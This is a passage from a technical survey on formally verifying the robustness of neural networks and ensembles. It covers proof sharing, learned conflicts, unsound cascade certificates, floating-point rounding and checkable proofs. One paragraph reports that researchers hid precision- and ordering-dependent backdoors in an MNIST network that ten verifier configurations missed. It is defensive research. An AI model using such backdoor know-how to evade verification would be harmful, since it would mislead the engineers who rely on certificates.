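The joint query is a MILP with a variable Iⱼ for each image j that is either 0 or 1. Exactly one of these variables must equal 1. If image j gives a neuron at the inner layer the range [ℓⱼ, uⱼ], and the largest of all the upper limits is u, the constraints on that neuron's value z are

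z ≥ ℓⱼIⱼ and z ≤ uⱼIⱼ + u(1 − Iⱼ) for every j.

The constraints confine z to image j's range when Iⱼ = 1 and have no effect when Iⱼ = 0, since a ReLU's output is never negative. If two images give the ranges [0, 1] and [4, 5], the solver can't choose z = 2.5, which a single box around both ranges would allow. The variables also show which image to remove when the joint proof fails.

The joint proof is sound because the combined ranges include every value that any region can produce at the inner layer. They may also include values that no input produces, so a failed proof only makes an image suspect. BaVerLy decides suspect images with MIPVerify, a sound and complete MILP verifier, which makes the procedure complete. MIPVerify can reuse the bounds from the second step, and the search for the remaining images continues where it stopped.

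Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen tested BaVerLy on 20 sets of 100 images, with all the images in a set belonging to the same class. They used groups of at most four or eight images, depending on the network. BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as running MIPVerify on one image at a time. The largest gain was on an MNIST network with 500 ReLU neurons, where the time fell from 23.6 hours to 5.8 hours. The smallest speed-up was 1.4. On the first 100 test images of each dataset, which contain only about ten images per class, the speed-ups ranged from 1.4 to 2.6.

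BaVerLy learns which group size to use from the number of regions it proves per unit of time. When it chose sizes at random instead, verifying three MNIST networks took between 1.5 and 4.5 times as long. Another version formed groups at the input layer and put one box around each group. It proved at most two regions robust in ten hours, while BaVerLy settled all 98 correctly classified images in 1.36 hours. The input-layer version differs from BaVerLy in both the layer and the shape, so the test doesn't show which matters more.

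These results show that grouping helps MIPVerify, on which BaVerLy is built, but not that BaVerLy is faster than the leading verifiers. The paper gives 1.21 as the highest speed-up for shared certificates, but that figure is for different images, and Fischer and colleagues obtained 2.9 for variations of one image. BaVerLy's clearer advantage is that it always reaches a verdict. On one MNIST network with ε = 0.1, it proved 69 of 88 correctly classified images robust, while DeepZ proved 56.

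### Conflicts and refinement

Templates shorten the fast, incomplete part of verification. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) try to shorten the branch-and-bound search that complete verifiers use for hard queries. Whenever such a verifier closes a branch, it has shown that no counterexample has that branch's combination of phases. Elsaleh and colleagues store this combination as a conflict and reuse it in later queries.

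A conflict from one query isn't always valid in another. Suppose a neuron is active when the input x is positive, and the margin is then 2 − x. For inputs between −1 and 1, the margin is at least 1 whenever the neuron is active, so the verifier can record "active" as a conflict. The conflict is still valid for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, but not for inputs between −3 and 3, because the margin at x = 3 is −1.

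To state the general rule, Elsaleh and colleagues describe a query by a set X of permitted inputs and a set Y of undesirable outputs. The verifier looks for an input in X whose output is in Y. A second query refines the first if

- both concern the same network,
- its set of inputs is contained in the first query's set, X₂ ⊆ X₁, and
- its set of undesirable outputs is contained in the first query's set, Y₂ ⊆ Y₁.

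Every conflict of the first query is then a conflict of the second. Otherwise, some input in X₂ would have the conflict's phases and an output in Y₂. That input would also be in X₁ and its output in Y₁, which contradicts the first query's result. An engineer can therefore reuse conflicts after reducing ε, or after narrowing the question from whether this 3 can become any other digit to whether it can become an 8, but reuse in the opposite direction is unsound.

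The verifier gives the stored conflicts to a SAT solver, a program for logical formulas with true-or-false variables, and consults it at each step of the search. Suppose a conflict says that neurons 4 and 12 can't both be active while neuron 9 is inactive. If a branch fixes all three neurons in these states, the verifier closes it immediately. If a branch fixes neuron 4 as active and neuron 9 as inactive, the solver infers that neuron 12 must be inactive, so the verifier doesn't need to split on it.

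In the first experiment, the verifier Marabou searches for the largest ε at which an MNIST network is robust, to within 0.001, for each of 1,000 images. It tries one value of ε after another and inherits conflicts only from queries with a larger ε. Robustness at one ε implies robustness at every smaller ε, so Marabou doesn't try smaller values after a proof, and all the conflicts it inherits come from queries that found a counterexample or ran out of time. Reuse reduced the average time from 315.6 seconds to 233.5, a speed-up of 1.35, and raised the number of images for which Marabou finished from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

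The second experiment, which gave the largest gain, uses 680 queries from training a network whose output serves as evidence that a spacecraft will dock safely. If Marabou runs out of time on a query, it divides the input region in half and tries each half separately. Both halves refine the original query, so they can inherit all its conflicts instead of starting from scratch. With reuse, the average time on the 491 queries that needed at least one division fell from 84.1 seconds to 43.9, a speed-up of 1.92.

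The third experiment looks for a small set of pixels that determines how a network classifies a traffic sign, whatever the other pixels are. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that the verifier could inherit. On those 70, reuse reduced the average set size from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, or about 0.5%. The sets shrank somewhat faster with reuse after the first 20 seconds, but the paper does not report a speed-up for this task.

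Shorter conflicts would probably help more, because each one rules out more combinations of phases. Elsaleh and colleagues do not remove phases that are unnecessary to a conflict, because finding them would take extra computation.

### Four conditions for templates to save time

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, tested templates on a much wider range of networks. Their study gives four conditions for templates to be worthwhile:

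- new queries match a template often,
- building the templates is cheap,
- checking whether a query lies inside a template is cheap, and
- the verifier can prove the property for the template itself.

The first three conditions follow from a simple model of running time. Let the network have L layers that each take time ν per query. An engineer builds m templates at layer k and uses them for r queries, of which a share ρ match. Building one template takes as long as λ full queries, and comparing a query with one template takes time η. The speed-up is then

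1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

Suppose a network has seven layers, with one template at the second. Building the template takes as much time as 20 queries, and each comparison with it adds 5% to the time of a query. For 1,000 queries, the template makes verification about twice as fast if 80% of them match and about 7% slower if none do. For only ten queries, verification takes about two and a half times as long as without the template, even if 80% match.

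The fourth condition conflicts with the first because of unstable neurons. A template's range for each neuron is at least as wide as that of any query inside it, so every neuron that is unstable in the query is also unstable in the template. A template that covers several queries must therefore include all their unstable neurons. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and each of ten queries makes 15 of them unstable. If the same 15 are unstable in every query, one template can cover all ten queries with 15 unstable neurons. If no two queries share an unstable neuron, the template needs at least 150, and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything. Several smaller templates would be more precise, but the engineer would have to build and check them all.

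Das and colleagues measure this overlap by the share of neurons in a layer that are stable in at least a given percentage of the queries. They calculated it for 12 networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 using six methods. For each image, they generated 1,000 queries that change between one and 30 randomly chosen pixels. In most of the networks, few neurons in the first layer were stable across nearly all the queries, and few queries matched a template there. Both figures were higher in later layers. Networks trained for provable robustness generally had more matches than those trained normally or against known attacks.

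This measure can indicate that templates will fail, but it can't guarantee that they will work. In the early layers of two CIFAR-10 networks, many neurons were stable across the queries, but few queries matched a template. If a neuron ranges over [1, 2] in one query and [5, 6] in another, it is stable in both, but a template has to cover [1, 6] to include both ranges.

### Measured gains and losses

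The study's main experiment concerns attacks that change any three pixels by any amount. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels. Two existing tools, Calzone and CoVerD, reduce the number of queries by proving robustness to changes in larger sets, each of which contains many sets of three. Das and colleagues took 75,000 of these larger-set queries for each of ten images per network. They compared three policies: no templates, one template at each of the second and third layers as in the earlier work, and their own method, FastCert. Before the main run, FastCert tries templates on 200 sample queries per image. It keeps them only at layers where the match rate is high enough to save time, and may use none.

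The table gives the results for Calzone's queries with the DeepZ verifier. Speed-ups are relative to using no templates, so a value below 1 means that templates slowed verification.

| Data and training method | Matched, fixed layers | Speed-up, fixed layers | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, provable patch robustness, large network | 87.0% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, provable patch robustness, medium network | 57.8% | 1.28 | 1.41 |
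| MNIST, provable patch robustness, convolutional | 68.4% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, robustness to several kinds of change | 43.7% | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| MNIST, training against known attacks | 0.5% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 56.0% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, provable patch robustness, large network | 46.3% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, provable patch robustness, medium network | 43.1% | 1.20 | 1.25 |
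| CIFAR-10, provable patch robustness, convolutional | 58.5% | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, robustness to several kinds of change | 3.5% | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, training against known attacks | 0.0% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The results, including those for CoVerD and for a simpler verifier that uses only boxes, cover 48 combinations. Templates at fixed layers slowed verification in 19 of them and made it at least 1.5 times as fast in only four, all on the large networks with provable patch robustness. FastCert was faster than the fixed policy in 46, by an average factor of 1.13. Where templates couldn't help, FastCert lost about 1.6% of the running time, compared with 10.1% for the fixed policy.

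Whether templates speed up verification depends on the verifier and the layer at which queries match, as well as on the training method. On the MNIST network with ordinary training, 56% of queries matched with DeepZ, but none did with the simpler verifier, and templates then made verification slower. On the MNIST network trained against known attacks, FastCert raised the match rate from 0.5% to 88.7%, but the speed-up was only 1.17, probably because most of the matches came at later layers.

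### Why the reported gains differ

The 2026 study is consistent with the original results for templates. Fischer and colleagues trained their patch networks with a method meant to make them provably robust to patches. Das and colleagues used the same verifier on fully connected networks trained this way and measured speed-ups of 1.20 to 1.91 for the fixed policy, close to the original range of 1.2 to 2. The poor results come mainly from networks trained in other ways. The queries were also more varied, since Calzone and CoVerD may change 100 or more scattered pixels at once, while a 2 × 2 patch changes four neighbouring ones.

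The study also covers only templates for incomplete verifiers, and only queries about one image at a time. DeepZ needed about seven milliseconds per query on most of these networks, so even a quick comparison with a template took a noticeable share of the time. The researchers switched off the complete solvers that Calzone and CoVerD use for queries the fast verifier can't settle, so the reported speed-ups exclude what may be the slowest part of a full run.

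BaVerLy needs a large set of similar images to work well, while learned conflicts need a series of queries in which later ones refine earlier ones. Joining regions creates unstable neurons, as a general template does, and BaVerLy limits this by keeping its groups small and removing images that don't fit. The problem doesn't apply to learned conflicts, because a conflict doesn't have to cover a new query's values. The speed-up of 1.92 excludes the 189 docking queries that never needed a division, although these took at most five seconds each and would hardly change the average.

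For an ensemble, templates would probably work better if each member had its own. A template for a composite network matches only when the values of all the members fall inside it. If each of five members matched 80% of queries, independently of the others, all five would match only 33% of the time. With separate templates, the verifier would continue only for the members that failed to match. For an averaging ensemble, the engineer could store the lowest margins proved for each template and average them with the other members' bounds. This would be sound because a member's lowest margin on a query can't be below its lowest margin on a template that contains the query.

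## When it is sound to combine separate certificates

Every method that divides the problem infers a property of the ensemble from what verifiers have proved about its parts. This inference can be wrong even when it looks obvious. In 2018, Wong and colleagues reported higher certified accuracies for cascades than for any single member, but in 2022 *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* showed that the cascades' certificates were unsound.

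### The general test

Let R be the region, and let F₁(x), …, Fₙ(x) be facts about individual members at an input x, such as "M₁ answers t" or "the margin of M₂ is at least 0.3". Let P(x) be the property that the ensemble should have at x. Combining the facts is sound if

1. a verifier has proved that each fact holds at every x in R, and
2. at every x in R, the facts together imply P(x).

All the facts hold for any input an attacker chooses from R, so P holds for it too. The weighted-voting rule is sound because certified members cast the same votes everywhere in the region, and those votes are enough to decide the result. Reusing templates and conflicts is sound when the earlier proof covers everything the new query can contain.

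An engineer can easily break the first condition by accident. If a verifier has certified M₁ for ε = 0.1 and M₂ for ε = 0.05, the combined certificate is valid only for ε = 0.05, where both results hold. Members may also rescale their inputs. The CIFAR-10 networks in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* divide pixel values by 0.225, so changing a pixel by 2/255 changes the network's input by about 0.035. An engineer who forgot this and gave the verifier 2/255 would certify a region less than a quarter as wide as intended.

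### "And" splits exactly, but "or" does not

Suppose the engineer wants to prove "A and B" at every point of the region. This is true exactly when A is true everywhere and B is true everywhere, so proving them separately is equivalent to proving them together. Local robustness of a single network has this form, so with ten classes a verifier can check the nine rival classes in nine separate queries.

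"A or B" is different because the implication holds in only one direction. If A is true everywhere, or B is true everywhere, then "A or B" is true everywhere, but the converse fails because A may hold in one part of the region and B in the rest. For example, the earlier pair of members with margins 4|x| − 1 and 3 − 4|x| always has at least one positive margin, but neither margin is positive throughout.

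Banerjee, Gomber and Xu point out in *Multi-Network Relational Verification and Certifiable Training* that the condition for an ensemble to be correct includes an "or", because an ensemble can be right even when a member fails. A majority vote of three combines "and" with "or", since it is correct if M₁ and M₂ are correct, or M₁ and M₃, or M₂ and M₃. Certifying two members proves that the same pair is correct throughout the region, which is more than the ensemble needs, because different pairs can be correct at different points.

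The rule reverses when a verifier searches for counterexamples. An input that violates "A and B" violates A or violates B, so the verifier can search for the two violations separately. But an input that violates "A or B" has to violate both, and only a joint search can find it or rule it out. The verification competition's files describe counterexamples, so the reversed rule applies to them. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a robustness query appears there as an "or" that is true if any other class wins. Version 2.0 of the file format, released in 2026, can also declare several networks in one specification, so an engineer can write a joint query without first building a composite network.

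Banerjee and colleagues prove an "or" by combining the members' linear bounds before minimising. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one member's margin is at least x + 0.5, and the other's is at least 0.5 − x. Each bound falls to −0.5 at one end of the interval, so neither member can be certified alone. But the larger of the two bounds is never below 0.5. A linear program finds this minimum by minimising t subject to x + 0.5 ≤ t and 0.5 − x ≤ t. The result is sound because the true margins can't be lower than their bounds.

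### Cases must cover the region

Splitting the region into parts is another use of "and". The property holds in the region if it holds in every part and the parts cover the whole region. The parts may overlap. If a program splits [0, 1] at one third but rounds the two ends to 0.33 and 0.34, neither part includes the values between them, and an attacker can use any of those values. A split on a neuron's phase leaves no gap if its cases are z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0.

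*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that includes coverage in the proof. The verifier divides a hard query among several worker threads, and each thread writes a proof for its own parts. Once every part has a proof, one worker adds the steps that derive the original property from those proofs.

Separate certificates can also prove an "or" if the input range is split into cases. If two members have margins 4|x| − 1 and 3 − 4|x|, the first is at least 1 when |x| ≥ 1/2, and the second is at least 1 when |x| ≤ 1/2. An engineer can therefore certify the first member on [−1, −1/2] and [1/2, 1], and the second on [−1/2, 1/2]. These three certificates prove, without a joint query, that the members never err together.

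In principle, dividing the input region always works for ReLU networks on the usual closed regions. Their margins are continuous, so if the larger of two margins is positive everywhere, a fine enough division gives parts that each have at least one margin that is positive throughout. But the number of parts may be enormous. Halving the range of each pixel in an MNIST image once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ parts.

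### Why a cascade's certificate fails

A cascade tries its members in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that obtains a certificate at the input. If none does, it usually returns the last member's answer. The cascade is claimed to be robust whenever the selected member is certified, which is appealing because only one member needs a certificate.

Suppose the cascade selects M₂ at x because M₁ has no certificate there. M₂'s certificate proves that M₂ gives the same answer throughout the region centred on x, but not that the cascade selects M₂ throughout that region. At a nearby input x′, the verifier checks a different region, centred on x′, so M₁ may have a certificate at x′ and the cascade may select M₁ instead.

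*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* turns this into a counterexample with two members and two inputs at most ε apart.

| | At x | At x′ |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | No certificate | B, certified |
| M₂ | A, certified | A, no certificate |
| Cascade | A, claimed robust | B, claimed robust |

For example, suppose members M₁ and M₂ take a single number as input, and let ε = 1. M₁ outputs A below −0.5 and B at −0.5 and above. M₂ outputs A up to and including 1.2 and B above that. At x = 0, M₁ has no certificate because its output changes at −0.5, while M₂ outputs A throughout [−1, 1]. At x′ = 0.8, M₁ outputs B throughout [−0.2, 1.8], so the cascade selects M₁ and outputs B.

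The cascade has now certified that its answer is A everywhere from −1 to 1 and B everywhere from −0.2 to 1.8. These results contradict each other between −0.2 and 1, even though both members' certificates are correct. A more precise verifier would not help, because the verdicts in this example are already exact.

### How often real cascades fail

The researchers attacked Wong and colleagues' published cascades, which have two to seven members. The table gives six of the 15 configurations. "After attack" is the share of test inputs that the cascade classified correctly and for which the attack found no counterexample.

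| Data and ε | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (large model) | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| MNIST, 1.58 (Euclidean) | 43.52% | 75.58% | 43.46% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 (Euclidean) | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% |

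The figures in the last column are only upper bounds on true robustness, because an attack can miss counterexamples. In the second row, a slower version of the same attack reduced the figure from 7.67% to 4.93%. So the cascade's 58.15% on CIFAR-10 does not show that it is more robust than its best member. The best member's 52.65% is proven, and the cascade's true robustness could be lower than that.

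In the paper's results, the cascades' accuracy under attack was lower than the best member's certified accuracy in seven of the 15 configurations, all on MNIST, and higher in the other eight. The introduction nonetheless describes it as "almost always lower".

In the first row, the attack refuted 88.71% of the cascade's claims, or about 85% of the test set. The best member was correct and certified on 95.54% of the test set. So on at least 80% of the test set, the attack succeeded against the cascade even though this member alone would have classified the input correctly whatever the attacker did. This happens because a small change to the input can remove a member's certificate without changing its answer, and the cascade then passes the decision to a weaker member.

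### A sound rule for cascades

The paper replaces cascades with weighted votes instead of repairing them. But while explaining the attack, it notes that if a member answers y at x, the cascade can't select that member at a nearby input where it gives a different answer, unless it is the last member. The following rule is derived from that remark and is not a result in the paper.

Suppose the distance is symmetric, so x is as far from x′ as x′ is from x, and the cascade uses the same ε to select members as to claim robustness. Then the cascade is robust at x if all its members answer y at x and the last member is certified there.

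1. Take any x′ within ε of x. The cascade selects either a member with a certificate at x′ or, if there is none, the last member.
2. If the selected member has a certificate at x′, it gives one answer to every input within ε of x′. By symmetry, x is one of those inputs, and the member answers y at x. So it also answers y at x′.
3. If no member has a certificate at x′, the last member decides. It is certified at x, so it answers y at x′.

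The proof needs only soundness from the verifiers. If one of them runs out of time at x′, this may change which member the cascade selects, but not the answer. The proof also needs the regions to be symmetric. If the attacker may only darken pixels, x′ can be in the region around x without x being in the region around x′, and the second step fails.

In the counterexample, M₁ outputs B and M₂ outputs A at both x = 0 and x′ = 0.8, so the rule issues neither of the two contradictory certificates. At x = −1, both members output A and M₂ is certified, so the rule issues a certificate. The certificate is correct, because M₁ is certified for B only at inputs of 0.5 or more, and the cascade outputs A at every input from −2 to 0.

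Agreement isn't enough without the last member's certificate. For example, the order could be reversed so that M₂ comes first and M₁ last. At x = −0.7 both members answer A, and M₂ is certified. But at x′ = 0.25 neither has a certificate, so the cascade falls back on M₁ and answers B. If the cascade rejected such inputs instead, agreement at x would be enough to rule out a wrong answer nearby, because the third step would no longer arise. The attacker might still be able to force a rejection.

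The repaired certificate requires a certificate from the last member, so the cascade's certified accuracy can't exceed that member's. In the published cascades, the last member is probably a poor choice for this role because it trained only on the others' failures. Even with the strongest member last, the cascade would certify no more inputs than that member does alone.

Some verifiers allow another rule. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a method that first calculates a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Ld. The network is robust at x if its margin there exceeds Lε. If M₁'s margin at x over each rival exceeds 2Lε, using the L for that rival, its margins still exceed Lε everywhere in the region. M₁ therefore remains certified and the cascade still selects it, whatever the other members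 answer. This rule is also a derivation. An engineer can certify an input if either rule applies.

### Rounding errors

These arguments assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 becomes 2²⁴. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1, in both formats.

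Rounding can make even the simple weighted-voting test pass when it should not. Suppose three members with weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are certified for class A, and an uncertified member has weight 0.6. The certified weights add up to exactly 0.6, so the uncertified member can force a tie and the ensemble should not be certified. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly above 0.6, and the test passes. If the deployed ensemble adds 0.2 and 0.3 first, it gets 0.6, and the tie is possible despite the certificate. Whole-number weights of 1, 2, 3 and 6 avoid the problem.

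Murray notes that rounding can invalidate a proof in either the verifier's calculations or the network's. The standard remedy for the verifier is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested what happens without this remedy by giving several verifiers nine small problems. They switched off the attacks that these tools normally run first to look for counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each reported two false proofs. The test is small and does not separate rounding from other faults in the software.

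Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, rounds outwards and gave no wrong answers. But it settled only two of the nine problems, both by finding counterexamples, so the test provides little evidence about whether its proofs are sound. The CPU version of PyRAT, which also rounds outwards, settled one problem.

A verifier that calculates exactly can still issue false certificates if the network it checks makes rounding errors. Murray tested a verifier that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. For three ordinary image classifiers at their standard values of ε, a search found no test image with a false certificate. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the huge intermediate values loses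 the small digits that decide the class. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but the search found counterexamples for 24 of the certified images.

False certificates at practical values of ε therefore seem to be rare unless someone has tampered with the weights. To exclude them, Murray calculates a bound on how far rounding could move the network's outputs anywhere in the region and requires the margin to exceed Lε by at least that much. With the tightest version of this bound, certified accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic fell from 95.40% to 95.31% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 27.52% on CIFAR-10, but it didn't fall in 64-bit arithmetic.

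Szász and colleagues show that a network's behavior can depend as much on the hardware and software that run it as on its weights. They hid a backdoor in an MNIST network that classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested ten verifier configurations, each against a backdoor that activates at a precision the verifier does not use, and all ten missed it. Another backdoor depends on the order of additions. On one GPU setup, it was active when the network processed images one at a time and inactive in batches of ten.

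This is a particular concern for ensembles, because an engineer may certify the members one at a time and then run them together for speed, which can change the order of additions. For an averaging ensemble, the engineer can allow for rounding by requiring the average of the proved lower bounds to exceed the average of the eᵢ plus e₀, where rounding changes member i's margin by at most eᵢ and the averaging step adds an error of at most e₀. These error bounds have to cover every order of additions the deployed system might use.

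Rounding also makes some counterexamples ambiguous. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted inputs slightly outside the region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie exactly inside the region. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, they still gave the tool full points but did not use its answer to penalise tools that reported a proof. They acknowledge that the verdict on borderline inputs can still depend on the software that runs the network.

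### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a clear counterexample by running the network on it. A proof that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and the verifiers that produce such results are large programs written for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an approach in which the verifier writes out its proof and a much simpler program checks it. Engineers then need to trust only the checker.

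The proof follows the verifier's case splits. In each case, a short list of multipliers can show that the linear constraints are inconsistent. In an example from Isac and colleagues, a network has three inputs between 0 and 1, and the question is whether its output o can be −2 or less. In one of the two cases, multiplying the constraints by 1 or −1 and adding them up gives

i₁ − 3i₂ − i₃ + a₁ − a₂ + o = 0,

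where a₁ and a₂ are the differences between two neurons' values after and before the ReLU. Here a₁ is at most 0, and a₂ is at least 0. The left side is therefore at most 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 − 0 − 2 = −1, so it can't equal 0, and this case contains no counterexample. The checker only has to repeat the addition, which it can do with exact fractions.

More than 99% of the proofs that Isac and colleagues' verifier produced passed an independent checker. The verifier gave a false verdict on one query, and its proof mechanism flagged the steps that might have caused the error. However, the proofs do not cover the simplifications that the verifier makes before its search begins, and nobody has formally verified the checker itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a checker that has been proved correct, but Isac and colleagues note that it does not support basic optimisations, which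 limits verifiers to small networks. Proof size is another obstacle. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces it by deleting intermediate results that the final argument does not use.

Checked proofs of this kind remove the verifier's rounding errors but not the network's, because they apply to a network that uses exact arithmetic. A correct proof for Murray's altered MNIST network could therefore still support a certificate that is false for the deployed network.

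*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving separately that a simplified network has the desired property and that its possible outputs include all those of the original network. An ensemble's proof could similarly combine a proof for each member with a short proof that these results imply the ensemble's property. The checker would also have to confirm that all the members' proofs refer to the same region.

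## How much is lost when members are verified apart

A sound way of combining separate certificates can still fail to prove that a robust ensemble is robust. Let the input be a single number x between −1 and 1, and let two members have these margins over the only rival class:

m₁(x) = 1.5 − 2·ReLU(x) and m₂(x) = 1.5 − 2·ReLU(−x).

The first margin is 1.5 for every negative x and falls to −0.5 at x = 1. The second is its mirror image and falls to −0.5 at x = −1. A perfect verifier that examines the members separately returns a minimum of −0.5 for each. These average to −0.5, so the averaging ensemble gets no certificate. But ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, so the true average margin is 1.5 − |x|, which never falls below 0.5. Verifying the members separately therefore underestimates the ensemble's lowest margin by 1.

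The loss is the average amount by which the members' margins at the ensemble's worst input exceed their own minimums. In the example, x = 1 is a worst input for the ensemble. The first member's margin is at its minimum there, while the second's is 1.5, which is 2 above its minimum. The loss is therefore the average of 0 and 2, which is 1. If one input is the worst for every member, the loss is zero.

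An engineer can bound the loss without a joint proof by attacking the ensemble. If an attack finds an input with an average margin of 0.6, the true minimum can't be higher than that, so separate minima that average −0.5 are at most 1.1 too low. If the attack finds a negative average margin, the ensemble isn't robust, and no better method of combining bounds can verify it.

### Two ways to recover the loss

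The first remedy is to add the members' linear bounds before minimising. For x between −1 and 1, the upper side of the triangle relaxation is ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, which gives m₁(x) ≥ 0.5 − x. Similarly, m₂(x) ≥ 0.5 + x. The average of these two bounds is 0.5 for every x. A verifier that minimises each bound first gets −0.5 for m₁ at x = 1 and −0.5 for m₂ at x = −1, so its average is −0.5, even though no single input gives both minima.

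The second remedy is to split the input range at zero and bound the members separately on each half.

| Part of the range | Lowest m₁ | Lowest m₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

This takes four bounds instead of two, but no query contains more than one member.

Some ensembles need both remedies unless the input range is split finely. For the earlier pair with margins 4|x| − 1 and 3 − 4|x|, adding linear bounds works only after a split at zero. Minimising the margins separately after that split isn't enough, because on each half one margin rises as fast as the other falls, and both have a minimum of −1. Separate minimisation works once the parts are short enough. On a part of length w on one side of zero, the separate minima average 1 − 2w, so the parts have to be shorter than 1/2, and five equal parts are enough.

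Splitting the input is rarely practical for images, so the loss depends largely on how much the members' linear bounds cancel when averaged. Suppose each member's bound has a coefficient of either +c or −c at every pixel, and each pixel can change by up to ε. Minimising the members' bounds separately subtracts εc per pixel. A joint bound averages the coefficients before minimising. If the signs are independent from member to member, it subtracts an expected 0.5εc per pixel for three members and 0.375εc for five. If the signs always agree, it subtracts the same εc as the separate bounds. Networks trained on the same images to recognise the same digits probably share many signs, so the real gain should lie between these two cases. RobBoost, the method of Zhang and colleagues, benefits from this cancellation.

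The same kind of cancellation can occur when probabilities are averaged. For ensembles of generative models, Maloyan measures how far a change to the input shifts a model's output distribution, using a quantity based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The ensemble's shift is at most the weighted mean of its members' shifts if the weights are fixed and all the models are evaluated along the same reference text. This bound is sound but can be loose. If a change to the prompt raises one model's probability for a word from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers another's from 0.5 to 0.4, their equal mixture doesn't change, although both members' shifts are positive.

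### Joint checks on small groups

For a majority vote, an engineer can avoid the loss completely without querying the whole ensemble. Let t be the correct class, and say that a member errs at x if it chooses any other class there. In a vote of three, t keeps its majority at x exactly when no two members both err at x. So t keeps its majority throughout the region exactly when no pair has an input there at which both members err. The engineer can check this with three queries, one for each pair, each on a composite network of the two members.

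The same argument works for any odd number n of members. The correct class loses its majority at x exactly when all members of some group of (n + 1)/2 are wrong there. The table gives the number of groups of this size and the largest number of phase combinations if each member has 20 unstable neurons.

| Members | Group size | Groups | Combinations, all groups | Combinations, whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
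| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.3 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 7 | 4 | 35 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁴² |

The division loses no precision because the condition is that every group has at least one member that is right, and a single query checks all the members of a group together.

Pair queries can succeed where separate certification fails. For example, three members might err only on [−1, −0.6], [−0.2, 0.2] and [0.6, 1], respectively. No member is robust, so a verifier can't certify any of them separately, but all three pair queries succeed because no two of these intervals overlap. The majority-vote theorem in Maloyan doesn't apply because it requires the same majority of members to give the right verdict throughout the region.

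Group checks take more computation as the ensemble grows. With 21 members there are 352,716 groups of 11, and each query contains more than half the ensemble. Results that take less computation can eliminate many of these groups. If a verifier has separately certified one of five members, every group that contains it is safe, and only four of the ten triples remain to be checked. With two certified members, one triple remains. With three, no triples remain, which is the ordinary rule for separate certificates.

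Checking pairs can also rule out joint errors by triples, because three members can't err together if two of them can't. Suppose that in an ensemble of five, either of the first two members may err together with any of the last three, but the first two never err together and no two of the last three do. Six of the ten pairs then have a joint error, but the majority is still safe, since any three members include either the first two or two of the last three. If seven or more pairs have a joint error, pair queries alone can't prove the majority safe, because some three members form three unsafe pairs, and the engineer has to query that triple directly.

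These checks prove that t keeps its majority, which is sometimes more than the engineer needs. If three of five members choose three different wrong classes, t loses its majority, but no wrong class has a majority either. If the ensemble rejects inputs with no majority, the engineer can instead check whether any three members ever agree on the same wrong class.

For an averaging ensemble, each group needs a numerical bound. If the ensemble has two copies of each member in the opening example, the four separate minima average −0.5. Pairing each m₁ with an m₂ gives both pairs a lowest average margin of 0.5, which is also the exact answer for the ensemble. Pairing identical copies leaves the bound at −0.5. The bound therefore depends on which members are grouped as well as on group size, and members that err at different inputs should share a group.

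### Choosing members by their shared errors

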